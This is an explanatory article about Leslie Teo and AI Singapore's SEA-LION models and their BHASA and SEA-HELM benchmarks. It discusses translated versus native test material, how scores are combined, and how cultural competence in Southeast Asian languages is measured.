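# Leslie Teo and AI Singapore on measuring how well language models handle Southeast Asian languages and cultures

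## Who Leslie Teo is and why AI Singapore built its own tests

Leslie Teo is an economist from Singapore who runs the product work at AI Singapore, the country's national artificial intelligence programme. The programme makes SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network), a family of open large language models for Southeast Asian languages. It has also built two test suites that measure how well models, including its own, handle the region's languages and cultures. The first, BHASA, came out in September 2023. Its successor, SEA-HELM, followed in February 2025 with a public ranking.

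A large language model, or model for short, learns from large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. ChatGPT is the best-known product of this kind. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models on equal terms. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their benchmark scores. Many benchmarks are English-centred, meaning that their material is mostly English or translated from English, and AI Singapore's argument for building its own tests starts from this fact.

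### From macroeconomics to language models

Teo came to AI from finance. According to his AI Singapore staff biography, *Dr Leslie Teo*, he earned a doctorate in economics and finance at the University of Rochester, worked at the International Monetary Fund, headed the financial surveillance division of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (the central bank) and was chief economist at GIC, the country's sovereign wealth fund. In 2019 he became head of data science at the ride-hailing company Grab, and he later moved to the insurer Great Eastern. In the Tech For Good Institute's April 2024 interview, *Increasing Southeast Asian Representation in AI*, he said he had been leading AI Singapore's product work for about a year and a half.

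In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed Teo to its new 40-member scientific panel on AI, which will publish a yearly assessment of research on the technology. Members serve three years in a personal capacity, as UN India reported in *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel*, so the seat is Teo's and not AI Singapore's. The United Nations' *Panel Members* list also gives an adjunct professorship at NTU, a Singapore university. (The Singaporean politician Josephine Teo, whom news reports on AI policy often quote as "Teo", is someone else.)

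SEA-LION is a government project. In *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, Tan, a senior minister of state, said that it began in 2023 and is part of a S$70 million national programme that includes a second model, MERaLiON. SEA-LION launched in November 2023, according to AI Singapore's *SEA-LION Inspires Community to Build AI Solutions That Solve Real-World Challenges*. Although it is a regional model, its training data was mostly English. In an interview that the Taipei Times carried in February 2024, Teo said the data was about 63 per cent English, about 13 per cent Southeast Asian text and a little over 9 per cent Chinese. He said that no other major model had a larger share of Southeast Asian text.

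AI Singapore trained the first generation of its models from scratch, to prove that local data made a difference. It then switched to taking strong open models from elsewhere and training them further on regional text. Teo described the change in a 2025 talk with the Thai financial group SCBX, according to a host's summary, SCB 10X's *From Labs to Nation-Scale AI Products* (2025). *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents versions built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. A later release, AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, is built on Alibaba's Qwen3.6. Ng and colleagues list eleven supported languages, including English and Chinese.

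Teo is the last of the 30 authors on that 2025 model paper, a position that usually goes to the head of the group. He is not an author on either of the papers that introduced the test suites. But most of the people who score the region's models also build one of them. Nine of the SEA-HELM paper's ten authors also co-wrote the SEA-LION paper, and the tenth works at Stanford.

### From BHASA to SEA-HELM

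Leong, Susanto and colleagues (2023) published *BHASA* two months before the SEA-LION launch. They had reviewed the existing tests and found little they could use. Their main inspiration was HELM, Stanford's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, which scores models on many abilities and on qualities such as fairness and robustness as well as accuracy. HELM covered only English. OpenAI Evals, a collection of user-contributed tests, spanned many languages but had only two tasks for Southeast Asia, one on turning Indonesian number words into numerals and one made up of Vietnamese exam questions. OpenAI had published strong scores for GPT-4 in Indonesian and Thai, but these came from a machine translation of an English exam. Leong and colleagues also faulted an early study of ChatGPT in Indonesian and two related languages for using only 30 to 200 sentences or documents per task.

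Their test suite had three parts. The largest consisted of eight general tasks, such as question answering, translation and summarising. Linguists wrote the second part, LINDSEA, by hand to test grammar and implied meaning. The third was a small set of questions on Indonesian and Tamil culture. Leong and colleagues called the suite a preliminary effort and said they covered few languages because their resources were limited. They ran it on GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5-Turbo, and found that GPT-4 did best in Indonesian and worst in Tamil.

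Susanto, Hulagadri and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-HELM*, renamed the suite after Stanford's HELM, added Filipino and opened the leaderboard. They also added tests of following precise instructions about the form of an answer and holding a conversation past the first reply, both of which people now expect from a chat assistant. Coverage at launch varied considerably by type of test.

| Kind of test | BHASA, September 2023 | SEA-HELM, February 2025 |
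|---|---|---|
| General language tasks | Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai, Tamil | Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai, Tamil, Filipino |
| Instruction-following and chat | None | Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai, Tamil, Filipino |
| Linguistic diagnostics (LINDSEA) | Indonesian, Tamil | Indonesian, Tamil |
| Culture | Indonesian, Tamil | Filipino |
| Detecting toxic text | One of the general tasks | Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai, Filipino |

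Only the general and chat tests covered all five languages. In early 2025, the leaderboard showed a Thai reader how well a model summarised Thai news and followed Thai instructions, but not how well it understood Thai culture.

The test suite still covered the same five languages when Jian Gang Ngui, who co-wrote both test papers, later presented the project in *SEA-HELM Framework and Leaderboard* (Ngui, 2025). Malay and Burmese were due in the next version, and Khmer and Lao were open to contributions. AI Singapore says its SEA-LION models support all four. Its suite therefore had no test yet for four of the nine languages that the models support besides English and Chinese.

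Ngui also explained how the leaderboard combines a model's results into a single SEA-HELM score. It converts every score to a scale from 0 to 100, then averages the tasks within each competency (such as understanding or reasoning), then the competencies within each language, and finally the languages. Tamil therefore counts as much as Indonesian, however many people speak each. More oddly, Filipino culture, a competency with a single task of 150 prompts, counts as much in the Filipino average as all the Filipino comprehension tasks together.

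### The reasons AI Singapore has given

Teo has said little in public about benchmarks. His interviews are about models and who gets represented in them. The episode description for Asia Society Policy Institute's *Dr. Leslie Teo on Singapore's Role in AI Development*, a podcast recorded ahead of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, lists localised models and open-source data as topics. The Business Times' *Leslie Teo* author page carries two opinion columns, with headlines about building with AI and about the AI work that will "compound" for the region. In November 2025 Alibaba Cloud announced a joint model and advertised that it ranked first on the SEA-HELM leaderboard among open models below a certain size. Teo's comment in the release was about making AI "more representative of Southeast Asia". The technical case for separate tests comes from Leong, Susanto, Ngui and their co-authors, while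 official statements such as Tan's are about the purpose of SEA-LION. Several of the reasons below are therefore primarily reasons for building regional models, and support separate tests only indirectly.

Teo told the Tech For Good Institute in April 2024 that most models learn from Western data, which leaves "biases and performance gaps for Southeast Asian languages", and he spoke of representing 600 million people. Susanto and colleagues made the same point in February 2025, citing more than 1,000 languages and nearly 700 million speakers, and wrote that major models such as Mistral and Claude did not support most of those languages. Their references for both models date from 2023, so the claim is about versions that were already old when the paper came out. Such claims go out of date quickly, which is a reason to keep testing.

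One of Teo's examples from the 2024 interview no longer applies to every SEA-LION model. He described a custom tokeniser, the program that cuts text into the short pieces a model processes. Tokenisers designed around English tend to cut other languages into too many pieces, and Teo called the popular ones "often English-centric". AI Singapore's custom version balanced the number of pieces per word against the share of words it had to split. The Qwen-based SEA-LION v4.5 uses Qwen's default tokeniser instead, perhaps because the default has become good enough, or perhaps because replacing it is too much trouble when starting from another developer's finished model.

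In his most quoted argument, from the February 2024 newspaper interview, Teo asked whether the aim was to "force every person in Southeast Asia to adapt to the machine" or to let people use the technology without having to speak English. This is a point about fairness, and it would hold even if every educated person in the region could manage in English. Teo did not apply it to testing, but a scoring rule in SEA-HELM comes close to doing so. In the instruction-following test, Susanto and colleagues multiply a model's accuracy by the rate at which it answers in the right language. A model that follows 80 per cent of its Thai instructions but replies in Thai only half the time scores 40 per cent. An English-only test cannot detect replies in the wrong language, the failure a Thai speaker would notice first.

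In the same interview, he also said that AI Singapore was "not trying to compete with the big LLMs" and wanted to complement them. Tan made a similar point at the SEA-LION summit in November 2025, when he described SEA-LION as "not a frontier model competing on the global leaderboards" but a base model grounded in the region. In GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*, Mark Pereira, who heads partnerships for AI products at AI Singapore, talked about smaller models that run on local devices and versions for particular industries.

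The makers of a model that isn't meant to win on global leaderboards need another way to show that it is useful, and a regional benchmark gives them one. That is a legitimate reason to build a test, but also a convenient one for AI Singapore, which chose the test and has its own model to measure with it. The tests gained a less self-interested use when the programme switched to building on other people's open models, because it then had to know which of those models already handled Thai or Tamil well.

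Teo came closest to commenting on benchmarks in half a sentence from April 2024: "By open-sourcing data and measures, we aim to encourage collaborative efforts". He did not say what he meant by "measures", but he probably meant tests. In its account of the summit, AI Singapore lists benchmarks for the region and more than a trillion tokens (pieces of text) among its releases. The aim is to let a small company or university in Jakarta or Manila check its own model without first paying for a test. Leong and colleagues put BHASA in a public repository. Susanto and colleagues planned to release LINDSEA and the two assistant tests under a licence that lets anyone reuse and adapt the material if they give credit and share the result on the same terms.

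Ngui's 2025 slides give the reason most directly about tests. Besides giving a snapshot of how models perform and assembling suitable measures for the region, he wanted SEA-HELM to "raise awareness of specific shortcomings to promote LLM development for the region". A developer can see from a low average for Indonesian that something is wrong, and LINDSEA is meant to locate the problem. It does this partly by showing a model two nearly identical sentences, only one of them grammatical, and asking which is more acceptable (Ngui's English illustration pairs "Did Jo have her dinner yet?" with "Did Jo had her dinner yet?"). Linguists sorted the items by type of construction, so repeated failures on one type point to a construction the model has not learned. But the method relies on developers outside the region caring enough to look at the results.

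Trust is the most recent of these reasons and the most commercial. According to SCB 10X's summary of the 2025 talk, Teo said that "trust makes you faster", rejecting the view that attention to safety and bias slows a project down. He argued that people who are confident a model understands their culture adopt it sooner and become willing to share their data. SCB 10X, which hosted the talk, mostly paraphrases him and gives no adoption figures to support this claim, but the claim does explain why a product team would want to measure cultural understanding. A customer who wanted evidence before trusting a model would need a test of their own culture, and at launch SEA-HELM had one only for Filipinos.

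## Does a high score in English show ability in Southeast Asian languages?

AI Singapore's researchers think a high score in English does not show ability in Southeast Asian languages. Their reasons form a single argument, though they have never set it out in steps. Most leading benchmarks are in English, and ability in English carries over to some languages much better than to others. Translating an English test does not solve the problem, because the translation keeps much of what was English about the original. A fair measure therefore needs native test material (text first written in the language itself), instructions in that language, and separate scores for separate abilities.

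### How English the benchmarks are

In 2023, Leong and colleagues wrote that most broad benchmarks tested only English. One exception, M3Exam, had 12,317 multiple-choice exam questions in nine languages, including Vietnamese, Thai and Javanese, but they objected that it did not target any particular language skill. Another, MEGA, covered five of the eight kinds of task they wanted, but they objected that its evaluation of GPT-4 included only two kinds of task.

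Tests in other languages have since multiplied. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025), a review that began with 370,000 papers from 2021 to 2024, identifies 2,024 relevant studies but describes the benchmarks as "predominantly focused on high-resource languages", the ones with plenty of digital text. The claim therefore needs a small correction, because the shortage is now more of tests in languages like Burmese or Tamil than of non-English tests in general. Ng and colleagues, including Teo, made a broader version of the claim when they wrote that most language-model research and development "remains English-centric".

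### From Indonesian to Tamil

Computer Weekly reported that models such as GPT-4 and Llama excel in English but frequently struggle with Southeast Asian languages. Leong and colleagues had tested GPT-4 in 2023 because it was arguably the best multilingual model of the time. It did best in Indonesian, followed by Vietnamese, Thai and Tamil. It was quite good at answering questions and summarising, and weaker at translation and at judging whether one sentence follows from another. On working out what a pronoun refers to, it scored about 75 per cent in Indonesian and 24 per cent in Tamil. Linguists wrote those items by hand for each language, and the Tamil set was an early version, so harder Tamil items may explain part of the 51-point gap but are unlikely to explain all of it.

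That was three years ago. In February 2025 Susanto and colleagues published scores for a much wider range of models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, an open model from China. The scores are not percentages of right answers. A model that guesses on a four-choice test gets 25 per cent, so SEA-HELM counts 25 per cent as zero and stretches the rest of the scale to fit:

score = 100 × (accuracy − chance) ÷ (100 − chance)

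A model that gets 62.5 per cent on that test is halfway between guessing and a perfect result, so it scores 50. On a two-choice test, the same 62.5 per cent scores only 25. Without this step, models would gain points in the average from easy guessing. The step also makes gaps look wider than they do in raw accuracy.

| Model (size in billions of parameters) | Indonesian | Vietnamese | Thai | Tamil | Filipino | Average |
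|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (undisclosed) | 74.5 | 68.1 | 64.7 | 64.2 | 73.0 | 68.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671) | 72.1 | 68.0 | 62.3 | 66.5 | 72.6 | 68.3 |
| Gemma 2 (27) | 67.9 | 61.6 | 63.1 | 64.0 | 70.5 | 65.4 |
| Qwen2.5 (72) | 69.8 | 65.8 | 63.5 | 44.9 | 66.6 | 62.1 |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 61.1 | 56.6 | 55.2 | 14.7 | 43.0 | 46.1 |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 53.4 | 49.8 | 39.3 | 13.4 | 42.6 | 39.7 |

GPT-4o's scores in the four original languages still followed the 2023 order, but its Tamil score was only half a point below its Thai score, and DeepSeek-R1 did better in Tamil than in Thai. The steep drop now appeared in smaller models. Qwen2.5 7B scored 46 points lower in Tamil than in Indonesian, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 40 points lower.

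Differences of a few points between languages mean little, because the languages are not all scored on the same tests. For example, the Indonesian average includes a test on metaphors, and the Filipino average includes one on culture. A drop of 46 points is too large to be explained by different tests, but some of it may reflect a failure to follow the required format. SEA-HELM's prompts, written in the language being tested, tell the model to put a set word before its answer (in Indonesian, *Jawaban*, "answer"). If the word is missing, the scoring program records no answer.

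The chat models probably knew more Tamil than their scores show. The base version of Qwen2.5 7B, which developers had not yet trained to follow instructions, scored 37.8 in Tamil, against 14.7 for the chat version. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 42.4 and 13.4. The comparison is loose because base models get five worked examples before each question, which show them the format, while chat models get none. The base average also leaves out the chat test. The gap between what a model knows and what it scores would matter to a developer who wants to fix the model, though it may not matter to a Tamil speaker who gets an unusable reply.

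It is harder to say how far the gap has closed since then, because the leaderboard's tests and scoring have changed. In January 2026 Susanto and colleagues added Malay, Burmese, Lao and Khmer, as well as a set of knowledge questions and new test methods. *gemma4 SEA*, a private project page from early 2026, reproduces the top 20 of the leaderboard's 62 models. It lists Gemma 2 27B at 51.08, while the 2025 paper gave the same model 65.4. A likely cause is the chat test, which scores a model by how often its replies beat those of a reference model. The reference was GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2025, but AI Singapore names the much stronger gpt-oss-120b in the description of its May 2026 model.

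Scores from the same copy of the leaderboard can still be compared. Gemma 3 27B has an overall average of 59.74, almost nine points more than its predecessor of the same size, and the top score is 60.82. The copy lists only open models, so it has no figures for the leading proprietary ones. Gemma 3 27B scores between 60 and 68 in Indonesian, Vietnamese, Malay and Filipino. All four scores are above its overall average, so its average in the remaining languages must be below it.

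*gemma4 SEA* also tested the newer Gemma 4 models, but only on knowledge questions. The largest model scored 78.77 in Indonesian and 66.43 in Burmese when it answered directly. When it could reason at length first, it scored 85.18 and 81.24, which cut the gap from about 12 points to about 4. That is a large improvement in Burmese, which most models of 2023 handled badly, though multiple-choice questions test whether a model can read the language, not whether it can write it. The project has no results for Tamil, the language in which GPT-4 did worst.

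### What a translation keeps from English

Translated text tends to carry traces of the original language, which linguists call translationese. A Thai sentence translated from English can be grammatical and still follow English phrasing more closely than a Thai writer would. A model that has learned mostly from English may handle such sentences better than ordinary Thai, so the test would overstate its ability in Thai. Mistranslations can instead lower the score by making a correct answer count as wrong. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of points therefore cannot correct the scores on a translated test.

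Even a flawless translation of an English test keeps its subject matter. OpenAI tested GPT-4 in Indonesian and Thai with a machine translation of MMLU, whose 57 subjects include American history and law. Some instructions also make no sense in another script. The English test behind SEA-HELM's instruction-following section asks for changes of capitalisation, but Thai, Tamil and Burmese have no capital letters. Susanto and colleagues removed those items and replaced some rules about counting letters with rules about counting numbers. *Déjà Vu* (Kreutzer, 2025), a study of what multilingual model testing can learn from machine translation research, uses this adaptation as an example of how to localise a test.

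*SeaExam and SeaBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers the most direct comparison of local and translated questions. SeaExam is built from school exams in the region, including questions on local history and literature, while SeaBench consists of open-ended, multi-turn conversations modelled on everyday use. Both separated models more clearly than translated benchmarks did. That matters to a company in Hanoi choosing a model, because a test doesn't help if every candidate gets nearly the same mark. But clearer separation does not prove that the order is right, which someone would have to check against the judgement of people who speak the languages. Four of the six authors also worked on SeaLLMs, another family of Southeast Asian models, so the finding comes from outside AI Singapore but still from people with a model of their own.

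Translated tests have the advantage of using the same questions in every language. SEA-HELM, for example, takes its causal-reasoning questions in Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai and Tamil from a single translated set. If a model does worse on the Tamil version, the cause is the language or the translation. With questions written separately in each language, the Tamil ones might be harder. Measuring the gap between two languages therefore requires translated tests, even though AI Singapore's researchers distrust them.

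### SEA-HELM's own translated tests

More than half of the original SEA-HELM suite was translated. In the 2025 paper, Susanto and colleagues marked each dataset as native or translated, which gives the following count for each language:

| Language | Tests with native material | Tests with translated material |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 8 | 4 |
| Filipino | 4 | 6 |
| Tamil | 4 | 6 |
| Thai | 3 | 6 |
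| Vietnamese | 3 | 6 |

In total, 28 of the 50 tests are translated. Five of these are translation exercises, which have to include a translated text, but the other 23 include the instruction-following and chat tests in all five languages. With abilities weighted equally, as Ngui described, translated tests make up about two-thirds of a model's Thai score and about 43 per cent of its Indonesian score.

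Susanto and colleagues reply that they chose native material "as far as possible" and that native speakers carefully translated the rest. This answers the complaint about errors and awkward phrasing well, but the complaint about subject matter less well. One Vietnamese instruction in the paper is to write a child-friendly summary of *The Lord of the Rings*. In an Indonesian chat example, the user asks for allusions to literature or history, and the reference reply from GPT-3.5 mentions Sherlock Holmes, Zorro and Ebenezer Scrooge. The Indonesian may be fine, but the exchange does little to test a model's knowledge of what an Indonesian reader would have grown up with.

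The reply also fails for the Tamil inference test, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Susanto and colleagues report that its questions were machine-translated, and elsewhere in the same paper they write that machine-translated benchmarks made with little community input raise doubts about authenticity and reliability. The effect is limited, since the test makes up only about a twelfth of the Tamil score. But the models did worst in Tamil, so a doubtful test is a bigger problem there than in the other languages.

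### Instructions in the user's language

Leong and colleagues gave GPT-4 its instructions both in English and in the language under test. It followed local-language instructions better than GPT-3.5-Turbo had, and sometimes did better with them than with English ones. Native speakers translated the instructions by hand, because MEGA had reported that machine-translated ones often contained errors that lowered scores. SEA-HELM gives instructions only in the language under test, on the grounds that a model that supports Thai should understand a request in Thai. This is the right choice for predicting what users will experience, but it is less suitable for finding out how much a model knows, as the Tamil scores of the small models suggest.

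The rule that lowers a model's instruction-following score for replies in the wrong language can misstate how many replies were both correct and in the right language, because it multiplies the overall rates for the two conditions. The model that scores 40, with 80 per cent accuracy and half its replies in Thai, could have met both conditions in anywhere from 30 to 50 per cent of its replies. In its May 2026 description, AI Singapore says that a correct reply in the wrong language fails, which would mean checking each reply for both conditions. Multiplying the rates gives the same result only if the model is as accurate when it replies in the wrong language as when it replies in the right one.

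Separate scores for each task are easier to justify, because a model can do well on one task in a language and badly on another. Susanto and colleagues found that Sailor2 8B, a model built for the region, did exceptionally well in Indonesian conversation but much worse at grammar and at following instructions. On FilBench, a separate leaderboard for Filipino, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B score 89.03 and 88.6 on classic language tasks, but 54.65 and 14.98 on producing Filipino text. A company that looked only at the classic tasks would wrongly conclude that the two models could write to customers in Filipino equally well.

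### Rank and level

General-purpose models also do very well in the regional tables, which is a serious objection to the whole argument. In the 2025 paper, DeepSeek-R1 scored within a point of GPT-4o, and neither is a specifically Southeast Asian model. If the best models in English are also the best in Thai, a buyer could use the English leaderboard instead of paying for a Thai test. A chart in Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2* also supports this objection. It plots models' Southeast Asian averages against their scores on English tasks, and a SEA-LION version of Gemma scores highest on both.

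However, one model at the top of a chart does not establish a correlation between English and regional scores, and the 2025 paper does not report one either. Susanto and colleagues conclude that significant gaps remain between English and the region's languages, but their score tables have no English column, so readers cannot use them to check how large those gaps are or how well English scores predict regional ones.

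Even if models' scores in English and a Southeast Asian language were perfectly correlated, the English scores could rank the models correctly and still be badly wrong about how well each one handles the other language. Suppose three models score 90, 80 and 70 in English and 60, 50 and 40 in Thai. The order is the same, so the English test is enough to pick the best of the three. But if a hospital in Chiang Mai requires a score of at least 75, two models qualify by their English scores and none by their Thai scores. The hospital should not use any of them yet, and it could learn this only from a test in Thai.

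The ranking of models can also change from one Southeast Asian language to another. Qwen2.5 72B beat Gemma 2 27B in Indonesian and Vietnamese but lost to it by 19 points in Tamil, so a single English ranking cannot match the order in both Indonesian and Tamil. Among the nine small chat models in the 2025 paper, the rank correlation between Indonesian and Tamil scores works out at about 0.73, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. With so few models that figure is rough, but it suggests that choosing a model by its rank in another language could lead to serious mistakes. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* reports a similar split for a later SEA-LION model, which was fourth of 55 overall but first in Tamil and Filipino.

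The objection is strongest for the largest models. GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 came first in four of the five languages in 2025, and GPT-4o missed first place in Vietnamese by 0.2 points. A buyer who could afford either would have lost little by trusting its general reputation. Someone choosing a model small enough to run on their own computers could have made a bad mistake by doing the same, because Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B were less than two points apart in Indonesian but 43 points apart in Tamil.

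## What it means for a model to be culturally competent

Teo used the Indonesian word *ojek*, the general term for a motorcycle taxi, to explain why regional models matter. He said in GovInsider's *How ASEAN’s first large language model will support businesses* that a Western model like Llama 2 might confuse it with Gojek, the ride-hailing company. He added that this hardly matters for a simple question, but it does for customer service or "deeper issues relating to values". The example is about vocabulary, though, and a model could learn what an ojek is without any change in the values its answers express.

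Public arguments for regional models often make this jump, which conflates three things that need separate tests. Cultural knowledge is knowing what members of a community commonly know, such as their proverbs, games and historical figures. Cultural sensitivity is answering in a way that members find appropriate. Agreement with a community's values goes further and means siding with most members on questions where people differ.

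*KALAHI* (Montalan, Ngui and colleagues, 2024), a set of test questions about Filipino life, includes a question about a nine-year-old at a family reunion whose grandmother holds out her hand. The expected answer is the *mano*, a greeting in which the child presses the elder's hand to their own forehead. A model might define *mano* perfectly and still tell the child to shake hands, which would show knowledge without sensitivity. A model that recommends the *mano* has shown both, but its answer doesn't show whether it would also side with the grandmother in an argument about whom the child should one day marry.

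### GPT-4's cultural knowledge in 2023

BHASA's knowledge questions covered language, literature, history and customs. Leong and colleagues chose questions that they thought people from each culture would find easy and put them to GPT-4 in Indonesian or Tamil. Native speakers on the team graded the answers from 0 to 2. GPT-4 earned about 24 per cent of the available points in Indonesian and 31 per cent in Tamil. It earned no points for traditional games in either language. It described Patok Lele, an Indonesian game played with two sticks, as a restaurant, and said that kabaddi, a sport with national tournaments in India, means betraying or cheating someone.

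GPT-4's Indonesian score was lower than its Tamil score because of a single task, even though it was much better at the Indonesian language. Twelve of the 34 Indonesian points were for writing *pantun*, a traditional form of rhyming verse, and GPT-4 got none of them. Without that task, its Indonesian score rises to 36 per cent, above its Tamil score. Composing a *pantun* is also closer to a skill than to a piece of knowledge.

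The team asked only in the local language, so some wrong answers may have come from misreading the question. Elsewhere in BHASA, GPT-4 translated a Tamil sentence meaning "Ravi passed away" as "Ravi became a pen". The scores also cover only one model in 2023, several generations ago.

### A low mark for an answer about gender transition

BHASA's pilot on sensitivity used six questions about gender and social norms. The raters were three volunteers for Indonesia and three for Singapore's Tamil community, all acquaintances of the researchers. They wrote their own answers first, then rated GPT-4's from 1 to 5 for naturalness, helpfulness and appropriateness. Leong and colleagues warned that the ratings were not representative of either community.

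One question comes from a user who describes herself as an Indonesian woman and asks how she can completely become a man. GPT-4 listed steps including consulting a mental health expert, hormone therapy and possibly surgery. The three Indonesian raters gave this answer an average of 3.67 for helpfulness and 2 for appropriateness. In their own answers, all three had written that transition has severe social consequences and that people should not attempt it in Indonesia.

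Leong and colleagues treat the low mark as a failure of competence, because GPT-4 did not mention how strongly Indonesian society disapproves or what obstacles the user might face. The criticism is fair, since someone planning a transition in Indonesia needs to know these things, whatever anyone else thinks of the decision. But the raters also wrote that people should not transition. A warning might have satisfied them if they meant this as practical advice, but no added information would have helped if they meant it as a moral judgement.

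A follow-up could have separated these explanations by showing the raters the same answer with a frank warning added. If the score rose from 2 to 4, that would mean the original answer lacked information. If it stayed at 2, the raters would be objecting to the help itself, and a developer could raise the score only by making the model discourage the user or refuse. The person asking is also Indonesian, but the average does not include her view of what is appropriate.

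Raters can give a low mark for reasons other than their own values. GPT-4 advised an unmarried couple in Singapore who wanted to live together, and the Tamil raters gave its advice 2.33 for appropriateness, although their own answers were generally positive about cohabitation. The scale defined appropriateness as fitting social or cultural norms, so they may have been reporting their community's disapproval rather than their own. Or the language may have put them off, since the advice contained a nonsense word and scored 1.67 for naturalness. With only three raters, it's impossible to tell which explanation is right.

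### Asking community members or using surveys

Susanto and colleagues argue for building cultural tests with members of the community. They object to the "top-down" approach, which relies on reference works and large surveys such as the World Values Survey. They write that outsiders often choose the subjects of such surveys, and that figures for a whole population leave out how individuals act in daily life. They also classify SeaExam and SeaBench as top-down, describing them as tests mainly of facts and local knowledge. They draw on the sociologist Ann Swidler, who described culture as a "toolkit" that people use to handle situations. On that view, a test should cover what someone would do, so they chose KALAHI, which was SEA-HELM's only culture test at launch.

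Montalan and colleagues began with popular Google searches in the Philippines but found that most of the topics did not represent Filipino life well enough. Four native speakers brainstormed more topics and wrote the first 84 prompts. Seventeen other Filipinos, of varied ages and incomes, then criticised the drafts in focus groups. They said the best answer can depend on whether the person asking is rich, religious or closely related to the others involved, so the team added personal circumstances to the prompts. Three more Filipinos took the finished test and averaged 89.1 per cent. The best of nine small models scored 46 per cent, compared with about 24 per cent for guessing.

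This method finds situations that a survey would miss, such as a shop assistant pointing the way with her lips. It is much worse at showing how opinions are divided. A survey can show that 60 per cent of a country thinks one thing and 40 per cent another, but KALAHI has one best answer per prompt, based on the views of people who spent most of their lives in Metro Manila. Montalan and colleagues acknowledge this limit and consider both approaches necessary.

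KALAHI also mixes the three notions. It classes 109 of its 150 prompts as "ethics" and 41 as "shared knowledge". A good answer has to be helpful and harmless in Filipino terms, where harmful means illegal, taboo or culturally insensitive. KALAHI leaves out honesty on the grounds that honesty concerns objective facts, while the benchmark is about how to act.

Advice that matches what people usually do is not always good, as one of their examples shows. A parent who is not rich asks how to help an eight-year-old with severe flu. Llama 3.1 8B recommended taking the child to hospital. Montalan and colleagues judged this culturally irrelevant, because poorer families usually try to avoid the cost, and approved of Gemma 2 9B's advice to provide rest, water and soft food. They may well be right about what most parents in that position would do, but those parents would be doing it for lack of money,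 and a severely ill child may still need a doctor.

### What SEA-HELM's culture score measures now

SEA-HELM's culture section now covers other languages besides Filipino. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION-v4.8*, a technical report from September 2026, gives culture scores in seven languages. Most of these scores come from a new test, SEA-NLI. KALAHI remains as an extra test for Filipino, and it now also has a version in which the model writes its own answer and another model grades it against criteria specific to each prompt.

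*SEA-NLI* (Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the first sentence of one example, Dan buys a Golden Pillow from a Thai fruit stall. In the second, he buys a bedding item. The second sentence contradicts the first, but only someone who knows that Golden Pillow is a variety of durian can be sure of that.

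The team collected 7,904 topics from Wikipedia and had GPT-5.2, an American model, write sentence pairs about them. Twenty-seven native speakers from eight countries checked the results, which led to changes in about 9 per cent of the labels. This is close to the approach that Susanto and colleagues criticised in 2025, and Susanto and Ngui are co-authors of both papers. The compromise is understandable, since repeating KALAHI's focus groups in seven languages would take far longer. But it means that in six of the seven languages the culture score now measures only "culture-as-knowledge", which is what Chomphooyod and colleagues say they are testing, whereas most of KALAHI was about how to behave.

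BHASA's Tamil questions were about epics, poets and games from southern India, while SEA-NLI's are about Singapore, so the two Tamil scores also cover different subjects. SEA-NLI's topics include Singtel, a Singaporean telecoms company.

SEA-NLI fixes a weakness of BHASA because every pair exists in both English and a local language. A model that fails only in the local language probably has trouble with the language, while one that fails in both probably lacks the knowledge. Across 17 models, failures in both languages made up between 8 and 26 per cent of cases. Llama 3.1 8B had the most failures in the local language alone, at 31 per cent.

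Chomphooyod and colleagues conclude that missing cultural knowledge causes most of the errors, but one of their experiments casts some doubt on this. They gave a 27-billion-parameter SEA-LION model a summary of each topic and told it to answer as a local. Its local-language score rose from 87.5 to 90.5 on the normal questions but only from 77.5 to 77.9 on the hard ones, so something besides missing facts must make the hard ones difficult. The answers to some may depend on how strictly one interprets "follows from". In one hard item, a customer at a Thai street cart usually asks for extra crunchy greens, and the model is supposed to infer that the customer asks for cabbage. Someone who knows the food could reasonably guess this, but the description doesn't strictly imply it.

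The September report compares SEA-LION v4.8 with Nemotron 3, the NVIDIA models on which AI Singapore built it. These are the culture scores for the larger size, with 120 billion parameters:

| Language | Nemotron 3 Super | SEA-LION v4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 0.0 | 37.7 |
| Filipino | 53.1 | 71.7 |
| Indonesian | 48.8 | 67.9 |
| Malay | 41.5 | 54.9 |
| Tamil | 18.8 | 47.5 |
| Thai | 50.2 | 62.0 |
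| Vietnamese | 35.5 | 50.8 |

Regional training clearly helped here, though part of the gain must be in language rather than culture. Nemotron averaged only 5 across all Burmese tests, so it probably scored zero on culture because it could barely handle Burmese. The smaller SEA-LION v4.8 did less well, scoring 49 on Thai culture and 50 on Vietnamese, while Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, an NVIDIA model of the same size, scored 66 and 63.

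SEA-HELM now tests cultural sensitivity partly under safety. It has added *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a set of 13,830 prompts and 7,810 responses that covers local norms and taboos, all approved by native speakers. This benchmark tests whether a model can recognise culturally inappropriate material, which is easier than giving appropriate advice. *CultureConverse* (2026) is closer to ordinary use, with 14,600 simulated conversations for testing assistants in ten languages of East and Southeast Asia.

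### Whose culture?

Teo told the Taipei Times that Western models had "a very particular West Coast American bias". He called them "very woke" and said, "They do not represent us." He added that AI Singapore was not offering the only perspective but was "just trying to rebalance it".

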